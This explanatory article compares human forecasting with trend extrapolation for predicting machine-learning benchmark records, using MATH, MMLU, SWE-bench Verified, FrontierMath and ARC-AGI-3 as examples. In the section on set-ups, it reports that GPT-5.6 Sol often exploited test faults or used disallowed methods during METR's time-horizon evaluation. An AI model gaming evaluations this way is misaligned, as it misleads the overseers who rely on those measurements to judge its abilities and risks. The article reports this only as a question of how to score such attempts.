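# Human Forecasters or Trend Lines: Two Ways to Predict Machine-Learning Benchmark Progress

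## Two ways to predict a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. People can predict what the best systems will score a year or more from now in two broad ways. In judgmental forecasting, people weigh various kinds of evidence and state probabilities, with or without calculations. In trend extrapolation, an analyst fits a curve to past data and extends it to predict future values.

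Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, faced this choice in August 2021. That March, the group had released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported that the best language model tested got 6.9% of the test problems right, which was still the record in August. The group wanted to know what the record would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, both for MATH and for three other benchmarks. It decided to pay professional forecasters, whom it reached through the platform Hypermind (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*).

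A curve was the cheaper option, and the MATH paper already had one in it. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, in four sizes. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 5.4%. The largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. Suppose that accuracy follows the formula

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(parameters)

so that every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points. A fifteenfold increase added 1.5 points, which makes b about 1.3. Getting from 6.9% to 40%, roughly what a computer science PhD student with no great liking for mathematics scored, takes another 33 points, or 26 tenfold increases. That lands near 10³⁵ parameters, which is the figure in the paper. GPT-3, one of the giants of the day, had fewer than 2 × 10¹¹. Hendrycks and colleagues called a model of the required size impractical and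 concluded that large gains on MATH would need new algorithms.

Their extrapolation runs over model size, but the group's question was about dates. To turn the curve into a score for June 2022, someone would have had to forecast how large models would be by then and assume that nothing but size would change. MATH was five months old and its record had not moved, so a curve over time was flat and even less useful. Forecasters had the same limited data, but they could also consider what researchers might try next. They had little apparent reason for optimism. Import AI (2021), a newsletter on AI research, had called the dataset "unbelievably difficult" in March.

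Other people have more pressing uses for such a number. OpenAI has to plan its safety measures before a model acquires a dangerous ability. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tracks and forecasts its models' ability to act autonomously under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Evaluation designers need to know how long a new test will stay hard. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems all score so near the top of the scale that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. Sarma and colleagues, who work at the policy research organisation RAND and state that language models did most of the drafting, also want governments to fix thresholds in advance. For example,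 once AI systems could complete multiweek software projects on their own, officials would revisit plans that assume slower progress. A forecast of when systems will cross a threshold gives officials some idea of how long they have to prepare.

### What goes into a forecast

Steinhardt's group asked forecasters to predict the state of the art, which is the highest score any eligible system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. The rules of the Berkeley contest excluded any system that had trained on the test problems. Because the state of the art is a maximum, one team with one good idea can raise it even if the typical system does not improve. In March 2021, the state of the art on MATH belonged to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which had extra training on a large set of mathematics exercises. GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had no such training, scored 5.2%.

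Forecasters usually give a forecast distribution rather than a single number. The distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and forecasters summarise it by percentiles. The outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the 25th percentile, and is equally likely to fall above or below the median, which is the 50th percentile. For example, Metaculus, a public website that pools its users' forecasts, hosted the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. For mid-2023, the pooled forecast had a 25th percentile of 70.7%, a median of 76.3% and a 75th percentile of 79.5%. The forecast therefore gave a 25% chance that the record would be below 70.7%, and the record turned out to be 69.6%.

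Whether that result counts as a surprise depends on the forecast distribution. In July 2022 Steinhardt had registered his own forecast for the same date, and 69.6% fell at its 41st percentile, slightly below his median and well within the range he expected. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the result fell at his 66th percentile. Two outcomes are far too few to distinguish skill from luck, which is why forecasters have to be scored on many questions.

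A fitted curve, by contrast, gives one value for each date. An analyst who wants a distribution has to estimate the spread separately, either by measuring how far earlier scores were from the curve or by guessing how far future scores might be.

Many forecasters begin with a base rate, which is how often or how fast something has happened in comparable past cases. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes two such cases. Researchers released GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, in 2018, and the top models beat the human score within a year. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019, and the top models were essentially at human level about a year later. Judging from these two cases, models take about a year to reach human level on a new language benchmark. In *Forecasting AI Overview*, Steinhardt writes that most expert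 forecasters treat such a set of past cases as a strong starting point. In August 2021, it was hard to decide whether MATH belonged in the set. Forecasters who counted it as another language benchmark would have expected fast progress, unlike those who put more weight on the 6.9%.

Superforecasters and domain experts come up often in this field. A superforecaster is a generalist whom organisers have selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions such as elections and wars. A domain expert, here, is someone who works professionally on AI, whatever their forecasting record. Steinhardt is one because he helped to build MATH. A 2022 tournament by Karger and colleagues compared the two groups on questions about MATH and MMLU.

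Knowing who is a subject-matter expert and who is a superforecaster isn't enough to tell who will better predict a benchmark score. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, summarises earlier research as finding that subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own area and that superforecasting skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another.

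### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks supply most of the examples in the debate over how to forecast AI scores.

- MATH asks for a single final answer, which a program can check, to competition problems in seven subjects. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. (The answer is seven.) Six university students who each tried twenty problems by hand scored between 40% and 90%.
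- MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at about 89.8%, an estimate that rests partly on guesswork.
- FrontierMath, which the research institute Epoch AI introduced in late 2024, is a set of hundreds of original research-level problems. More than 70 mathematicians wrote them, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), and Epoch AI kept them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. Its creators thought that many of the problems could cost a seasoned mathematician hours or days, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes.
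- SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source projects in the programming language Python. A system has to write a change to the code, and it earns credit only if the new code passes tests that the system cannot see. Software developers screened the problems for OpenAI, which released the set in 2024.

The same score can mean different things on different benchmarks. A score of 30% on MMLU is barely better than guessing, while on MATH in 2021 it would have been more than four times the record. Anyone who fits a trend line or asks a panel for a forecast needs to know what score guessing would produce and what the top of the scale means.

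### Statistical and judgmental methods

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), divides forecasting techniques into statistical and judgmental ones, following the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (2001). Trend extrapolation is the most common statistical technique. Judgmental techniques include surveys, interviews, prediction markets and forecasting tournaments. A few methods, such as writing scenarios, fit neither class.

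Alur and colleagues explain the difference with an example from real estate. A company that wants to know whether a property will gain value next year can build a statistical model from the prices of similar properties and recent market movements. If a news article then reports that a nearby building's foundation is shifting and the building has begun to tilt, anyone can see that this is bad for the price, but it is hard to turn the article into a number the model can use.

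Statistical forecasting has had a well-known success in AI. In the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line. They correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues contrast this with the generally poor record of AI forecasts. They suggest that the chess forecast did better because chess has an accepted rating, while most of the failed forecasts were about something as loose as "machine intelligence". A benchmark score is much closer to a chess rating in this respect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also polled a small panel of experts on forecasting methods. The panel found statistical techniques more promising but still saw a good deal of use for judgment, an opinion that nobody had yet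 checked against results.

In practice the two classes overlap, because forecasters often use trends as evidence. For his July 2022 forecast on MATH, Steinhardt looked at the overall pace of progress. He also went through ways researchers might raise the score, estimated how many points each might add, and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points.

Trend lines also depend on human judgment, because whoever fits a curve has to choose its shape. In the MATH paper, a straight line through two GPT-2 scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reached 40% at 10³⁵ parameters. But a straight line must eventually pass 100%, which no score can do, so an analyst might prefer an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off below 100%. A standard logistic curve through the same two scores reaches 40% at about 10¹⁹ parameters. The two estimates differ by a factor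 of 10¹⁶, and the scores give almost no help in choosing between the curves because they cover only the bottom of the scale.

The analyst also has to choose which data to include. The figure of 10³⁵ matches a line through the GPT-2 models alone. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, trained on MATH itself, scored 5.6%, below all but the smallest GPT-2. Including it would make the trend close to flat, though it could reasonably be left out because it had not received the extra mathematical training that the GPT-2 models had.

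A trend line's forecast also depends on the starting date the analyst chooses. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of the problems. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A straight line between those two scores rises about 2.6 points a month and would reach 100% in about seven more months. But in the last six months of that period, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. A line through those six months rises one point a month and would reach 100% in about nineteen more months.

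Both lines ignore OpenAI's audit of 138 of the problems that its models often failed. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or instructions for 59.4% of them, about 82 problems. A system that solved every problem in the set except those 82 would score about 84%. It might score higher if the answers were in its training data, and OpenAI found that every leading model it checked had been trained on at least some of the problems. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labelled "Flawed". The scores alone show a slowdown but not the reason for it. An analyst who had read the audit would flatten the curve near the top, using the same kind of evidence as the article about the tilting building.

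The two methods therefore differ in degree, but the difference still matters to someone commissioning a forecast. An analyst who fits a curve can publish the formula, the data and the starting date, and anyone who disagrees can change one of them and see how much the forecast changes. A panel's choices mostly go unrecorded unless somebody asks the members for their reasons. But the panel can take account of an audit or a new training method on the day it appears, before it has affected the scores.

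## Writing a benchmark question that can be settled

In September 2026, the question "What is the record on ARC-AGI-3?" had two correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a system has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the GPT-6 Astra model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes a model the problem, carries out its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see.

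The two answers are 37 points apart. The eighteen-month and six-month trend lines for SWE-bench Verified would be only about ten points apart after another half-year. In Epoch AI's analysis of a survey of 421 forecasters, the median forecast's largest miss on any benchmark scored in percent was 20 points. A client who forgets to name the harness can therefore lose more accuracy than a better forecasting method would provide.

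Resolution criteria are the written rules for determining the answer to a forecasting question, and resolving a question means announcing its answer under those rules. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, argues that forecasting works best with clear definitions but that writing them for AI takes a lot of work, because terms such as "human-level" have many possible meanings. Even for a benchmark score, which is already a number, the question writer has to specify which systems are eligible, which tools they may use, which version of the test and which set-up count, who may report the score and by what date, and who decides doubtful cases.

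### Eligible systems and tools

AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers on AI, ran the survey from November 2024 to January 2025. It asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they did not count the 71.7% OpenAI had reported for its model o3 on SWE-bench Verified because it came from the best of five attempts at each problem. Picking the best attempt requires access to the hidden tests, which working software engineers generally don't have, so they counted only single attempts. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, they accepted a best-of-128 result because it cost less than paying people to reach the same level.

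Under these rules, the SWE-bench Verified record rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024. Including o3's score would make the rise almost 17 points instead of 7, and the trend line much steeper. A forecaster who knew the rule could leave o3 out, but the survey materials made this hard. The survey first gave 55% as the starting score, and the organisers updated it several weeks later to 71.7%, according to Epoch AI. That was the o3 score that Binksmith and colleagues ruled out. Some respondents reasoned from 55% and others from about 72%, when the best eligible score was 62%.

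The dispute over tools on MATH began in August 2023, when researchers reported a score of 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The record at the end of June had been 69.6%. A reader of the Metaculus question asked whether the new result would count for later dates, since nothing in the question's text ruled it out. The team that built MATH replied that it would not, because the benchmark did not allow calculators. They had announced this rule in early 2022 in a comment on another question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

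The team argued against letting models run code. A short script can try a thousand possible answers to some competition problems and keep the one that works, so the score would no longer measure problem-solving. The students who set the human baseline had also worked without calculators. Others replied that the code runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a model could in principle contain a calculator anyway. Either allowing or forbidding code is workable, and the right choice depends on whether the client cares about the model's own mathematical ability or about what people can do with it.

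A trend line fitted to both kinds of result would show a 15-point jump within weeks, though the code may account for most of it. A forecaster who had read the ban could ignore the jump, but only after finding a comment under another question. The ban mainly changed when the record would pass a given level. Barnett's question resolved at 94.8% in January 2025, well above the excluded score.

### Who reports the score, and by when

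Companies often report higher scores for their own models than outside testers do. On FrontierMath, OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, while the highest score in Epoch AI's tests was about 18.7%. The AI Digest survey gave respondents 24% as the starting score, then resolved the question at 40.7%, a figure from Epoch AI's tests. The record rose by about 17 points in a year if measured from OpenAI's number, but by 22 if measured from Epoch AI's. A trend line that starts at OpenAI's score and ends at Epoch AI's would therefore understate the pace of progress by about a quarter.

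The criteria left room for argument while the question was open. On Manifold, a site where users bet play money, traders on *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* disagreed over a 32% score from OpenAI's internal tests. One trader thought companies had too strong an incentive to inflate their results, and pointed out that the score was more than double what Epoch AI had found. Another thought OpenAI had reported the score honestly but for a different system, because it had probably run the model many times on each problem and combined the attempts. Manifold had already paid out an earlier market based on the 32% score. The second trader wrote that if AI Digest rejected the score, that payout would probably have to be reversed.

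A strict reporting rule prevents this kind of dispute. ARC Prize (2025) recognises a score as verified only if the system earned it on the hidden test set, through the foundation's verification process. Verification takes time, so a system may be the best in the world for weeks before anyone verifies its score. Forecasters can allow for this delay if they know the rule.

Deadlines can matter even more than reporting rules. The first questions in the 2021 Berkeley contest closed on 30 June 2022, the same day a model called Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3%. Forecasters had predicted 12.7%, which was almost 38 points too low. If the deadline had been a day earlier, their forecast would have been about six points too high. Nobody could have predicted the exact day of the release with either method, but a person could have allowed for a sudden jump, which the flat trend line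 did not. The contest also had three later deadlines, which made it less dependent on any single day.

The criteria should also specify whether a score must be public by the deadline or only exist by then. One participant in the 2022 forecasts skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did. The time of day also needs care. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced the next AI Digest survey, set the closing time at the end of the day "anywhere on Earth", and a commenter still questioned which time zone that meant.

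### The version of the test

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of posts about AI.

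On a trend line that joined May's scores to July's, the correction would look like progress. Epoch AI has since tested a selection of older models on the corrected problems, which gives analysts a shorter series of comparable scores. Someone who read the notice in May could have raised a forecast for the late summer before any corrected score appeared, but that would have been right only if the question referred to the corrected version. If it referred to the original problems, the notice was a reason to expect a low ceiling on scores. Forecasters had made a similar allowance in 2025 on Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, where one listed reason for a lower forecast was an error rate of "probably 10%".

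A benchmark's name often doesn't identify the exact test. "MATH" can mean the full set of 5,000 test problems or, in Epoch AI's evaluations, the 1,324 hardest of them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench Hard as separate tests. The AI Digest survey included OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period, but kept the name. Binksmith and colleagues avoided this problem for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, by tying the question to the 40 tasks published in August 2024.

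### The set-up

The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ mainly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting the oldest part. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

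ARC Prize had to decide whether such changes were fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer designed.

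Claude Opus 5 raised the record with the Standard harness from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to 30.2% when Anthropic released it in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Astra then raised it to 62.7%. But the comparison that spread, including in TNW's own launch coverage, was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Those figures imply a gain of 92 points between the two OpenAI models, but the gain is 55 points when both use the Standard harness.

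The set-up also includes how testers treat cheating. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. The model often exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the tasks disallowed. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and doing so gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The highest figure is over four doublings above the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule could change the slope of any trend line that ended with this model. A person who knew METR's usual rule would have reason to forecast nearer the bottom of the range, although METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

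A question writer can save effort by using a set-up that is already fully documented. For example, Epoch AI publishes the exact instructions it gives models for FrontierMath. A model may run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and has a limit of one million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. It gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

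### Doubtful cases

Some disputes arise from events after a question opens. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would rate the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from one of its models as "High" by the end of 2025. In April, OpenAI replaced the framework it used for the rating. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question would resolve as ambiguous, but Epoch AI later listed the answer as yes. The OSWorld result also changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error.

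The person who decides how a question resolves shouldn't gain from the decision. AI Futures Project reports that Eli Lifland, who was in charge of the survey's resolution decisions, committed to staying anonymous on its leaderboard for this reason. It would be even safer to use a judge who makes no forecast.

The most important rules belong in the question itself, because forecasters don't always read rules that are given elsewhere. The survey's background notes on RE-Bench gave an estimated maximum score for each of the seven problems, and these average 1.82. Some respondents forecast a higher score than that, and Epoch AI suspects they had not considered the limit.

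### A sample question

The question below uses the Standard harness, which suits a client who wants to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness would leave almost nothing to forecast. The deadline is less than six months away because the Standard record more than doubled between July and September 2026, and most forecasts for a much later date might cluster near 100%.

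*What will be the highest score, in percent, on the ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private set that ARC Prize has published for any AI system using its Standard harness by 23:59 UTC on 31 March 2027?*

- Starting score: 62.7%, which GPT-6 Astra reached at its "max" reasoning setting in September 2026. The organiser checks this figure on 15 October 2026, when the question opens, and updates it if ARC Prize has published a higher eligible score.
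- Eligible systems: any AI system from any developer, whether or not the public can use it, at any reasoning setting and any cost. If ARC Prize lists a system at several settings, the highest score counts.
- Tools: only what the Standard harness gives every model. Results from systems that run code, search the web or use software written for the games do not count.
- Reporting: the score must appear as an official result on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* or in a report by the foundation. Developers' own figures and scores on the public games do not count.
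- Date: the day of publication decides. A score that ARC Prize measures in March and publishes in April does not count.
- Version: the hidden games and scoring formula in use on 15 October 2026. If ARC Prize changes either, only scores on the old version count. If it publishes no more of those, the last record on the old version is the answer.
- Set-up: the Standard harness as it works on 15 October 2026, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. If ARC Prize changes the harness, the rule for a new version applies.
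- Cheating and corrections: a score does not count if, by 14 April 2027, ARC Prize has withdrawn it or attributed it to a fault in the test. If ARC Prize corrects a score by that date, the corrected figure counts.
- Doubtful cases: the organiser names a judge before the question opens. The judge makes no forecast, decides by 30 April 2027 and publishes the reasons. The judge may void the question only if ARC Prize's records no longer show the highest eligible score.

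## Extending a trend in benchmark scores

An analyst who extends a trend collects the record scores and their dates, chooses a type of curve, fits it, reads off its value at the target date and attaches an uncertainty range. MMLU in mid-2022 is a good example because it had a short but usable series. Systems eligible under the contest rules had scored 43.9% in July 2020, 48.9% in October 2020, 60.0% in December 2021 and 67.5% in March 2022. The target date was 30 June 2023.

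The simplest curve is a straight line, score = a + bt, where t is time in months and b is the gain per month. A line from the first score to the last rises 23.6 points in 20 months, or about 1.2 a month. Fifteen more months at that pace would take the record to 85.5%, compared with the actual record of 86.4%.

The least-squares line is a more common choice. It uses all four scores and minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the scores. It rises by 1.05 points a month and gives 82%.

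The typical gap between these scores and the line is 2.2 points. An analyst who used only that gap would give an 80% range of roughly 79% to 85%, which misses the result. The standard formula for the error of an extended line is

error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

where s is the typical gap, n is the number of scores, t* is the target date and t̄ is the average date of the scores. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the data. Here it is larger than the other two terms together, because the target date lies so far beyond the last score. The error comes to 4.1 points, and with only four scores the 80% range is 74% to 89%. Even this wider range assumes that the trend itself continues.

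### Straight lines and S-curves

On ARC-AGI-3, a straight line through the Standard-harness records of July and September 2026, 30.2% and 62.7%, would pass 100% before the end of October 2026. An S-curve avoids this:

score = c + (L − c) / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

The floor c is the score that guessing would earn, which is 25% on MMLU and close to zero on MATH. The ceiling L is the highest score a system can reach, and errors in the answer key can push it below 100%. The number a moves the curve earlier or later, and b controls how fast it rises. Rearranging the formula gives

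ln((score − c) / (L − score)) = a + bt

The left side is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), of the score's position p between floor and ceiling. An analyst can therefore convert each score to a logit, fit a straight line to the logits, and convert the line back to scores. The S-curve is steepest halfway between floor and ceiling, where its slope is b(L − c)/4.

An S-curve through the first and last MMLU scores, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, gives a forecast of 84% for June 2023. Wrongly setting the floor to zero lowers the forecast to 81%. Keeping the floor at 25% but lowering the ceiling to 95% gives 82%.

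The ceiling is much harder to estimate when all the scores are low. The left side of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out. The analyst is better off taking the ceiling, L, from outside the series, such as from an audit of the test, than fitting it to the scores.

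### Why records need special care

A record score is the best of many attempts, so it can rise without any system improving. Suppose ten teams each have a system with an 80% chance of solving any problem in a 500-problem test. Their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the best score would be about 83% on average. With a hundred such teams, it would be about 84.5%. If a benchmark becomes more popular over time, part of the trend line's slope comes from the larger number of attempts.

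Teams also put different amounts of work into the software around a model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a few basic tools and got about 33%. The best public system known to use the same model scored 62.2%. The researchers therefore fitted one curve to results from their own simple set-up and another that included the public records. The second curve is closer to a forecast of the state of the art, but its points come from different set-ups.

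Pimpale and colleagues include a score in the trend only if no earlier system scored higher, which can reduce dozens of models to a handful of points. Fitting the line to all the models would use more data, but it would then follow the average system, which scores lower than the best ones and may improve at a different rate.

The record also stays flat until somebody beats it, then jumps. A line fitted to the days on which it jumped is therefore above the record on most other days. The MMLU record, for example, stood at 60.0% for almost four months before it jumped to 67.5%. For a question with a fixed deadline, the analyst can reduce this error by fitting the line to the record at the end of each month. The repeated values add no new information, so they should not narrow the uncertainty range.

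### MATH with one score and with two

The flat line that MATH's single record allowed in August 2021 was 43 points too low by June 2022.

By July 2022 there had been two record scores, 6.9% on 5 March 2021 and 50.3% on 30 June 2022. The record rose 43.4 points in 482 days, or about 2.7 points a month. A straight line at that pace reaches 83% on 30 June 2023. Steinhardt's rougher figure at the time, 2.9 points a month, gives 85%. An S-curve fitted to the same two scores, with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, gives 88%. The actual record on that date was 69.6%, so these forecasts were between 14 and 18 points too high.

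The S-curve gave the highest forecast, even though it has to level off, because 50.3% is almost exactly halfway up, where an S-curve is steepest. To get 69.6% from an S-curve through the same two scores, the analyst would have had to set the ceiling at about 73%. The actual ceiling was higher, since the record later reached 94.8%.

The error came from assuming that the pace would continue. Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, gained almost 17 of those points by answering each problem many times and giving its most common answer. That method could still be improved, but the gain from introducing it could come only once. In July 2022, Steinhardt allowed for a slowdown by assuming that progress would run at 60% of its earlier pace, which gives 71%. The 60% was a guess, and it could not have been calculated from two scores. Two scores also can't be used to estimate an uncertainty range, because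 a straight line fits any two points exactly and leaves no deviations to measure.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks they can barely do. For the latter, he says a straight line might put success decades or centuries away, and he would reason instead from the computing power and data that the human brain needs to learn the task. MATH in 2021 and MMLU in 2022 both fit his rule. MATH in 2022 doesn't fit so well, because systems could already solve half the problems and the line still missed by at least 14 points. This may be because MATH had only two records, so a single jump set the slope, whereas MMLU had four.

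### Forecasting from computing power and from other benchmarks

A date stands in for everything that changes as time passes, including larger models and better training methods. Some analysts replace it with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They keep the same S-curve but use the logarithm of compute in place of t. David Owen did this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) for BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, he found that compute predicted the pooled score but not the scores on individual tasks. Pooling helps because tasks that improve suddenly do so at different points, so their average rises more smoothly.

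Compute is also hard to use as a predictor because developers no longer publish it for most leading models and get different levels of ability from the same amount. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a measure that works across developers. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%. Within each family, the main combination rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

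Ruan and colleagues then used 47 weaker models to fit S-curves that predict scores on other tests from the three combinations, and checked the curves on 30 stronger models. On four tasks where earlier researchers had seen scores jump suddenly from near chance to high, these predictions were much more accurate than predictions from compute. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, again with good results. This is stronger evidence than a fit to old data, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that did not exist yet.

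However, the method predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on others, so it cannot forecast next year's record before the model has been tested. Pimpale and colleagues forecast future scores in two steps. They fit a straight line from release date to a general measure of ability, and then an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score. For the general measure, they tried both PC-1, the main combination from the principal component analysis, and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.

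They tested six versions of the method on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each version to the earlier groups, then used it to predict the record-setting scores in the next one. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

| General measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
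|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting PC-1 from the date, and then the benchmark score from PC-1, worked best. Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings instead for their published forecasts because these were available for almost all leading models. One of those forecasts was a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. The errors in the table are a weak guide to the accuracy of year-ahead forecasts because some test periods lasted only two months.

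For RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems, they refitted the curves to 10,000 random resamples of their data to see how much the forecast varied. The central forecast was that systems would match human experts around December 2026, but the 95% range was wide, from August 2025 to May 2033.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmarks usually saturate before they have produced a long series. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by joining 38 benchmarks together. Their formula is

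score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They estimated all these numbers at once from 1,324 scores by 179 models. Models that took several benchmarks link the easy tests to the hard ones. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with rescaled numbers, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

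The scale needs a fixed point, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives them scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and 26% and 50% on an equally steep test with a difficulty of 2.65. The same improvement in capability adds 10 points on WinoGrande and 24 on the harder test, so a trend in raw scores depends heavily on the test's difficulty.

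The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. At that pace, the record on the harder test would go from 50% to 63% in a year and to 75% in two.

A single number leaves out the strengths and weaknesses of particular models. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability implies, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Ho and colleagues suggest that extending the benchmark's own scores may be better when such differences are large. The joint scale is most useful for a new benchmark with few scores, but the difficulty of such a benchmark is also the hardest to estimate. If nearly all models score close to zero, Ho and colleagues expect the fit to overestimate the difficulty, and a forecast based on it would be too low.

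### Choosing the fitting window

Forecasts of METR's time horizons depend heavily on the period an analyst fits. The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has no upper limit, so METR fits exponential growth. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged set of tasks, including a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The table projects that figure one year ahead by multiplying it by 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

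| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. That range produces a forecast of 26 to 57 hours, which excludes the forecasts from both of the other windows. The statistical range for one window therefore understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out the uncertainty about which window to use.

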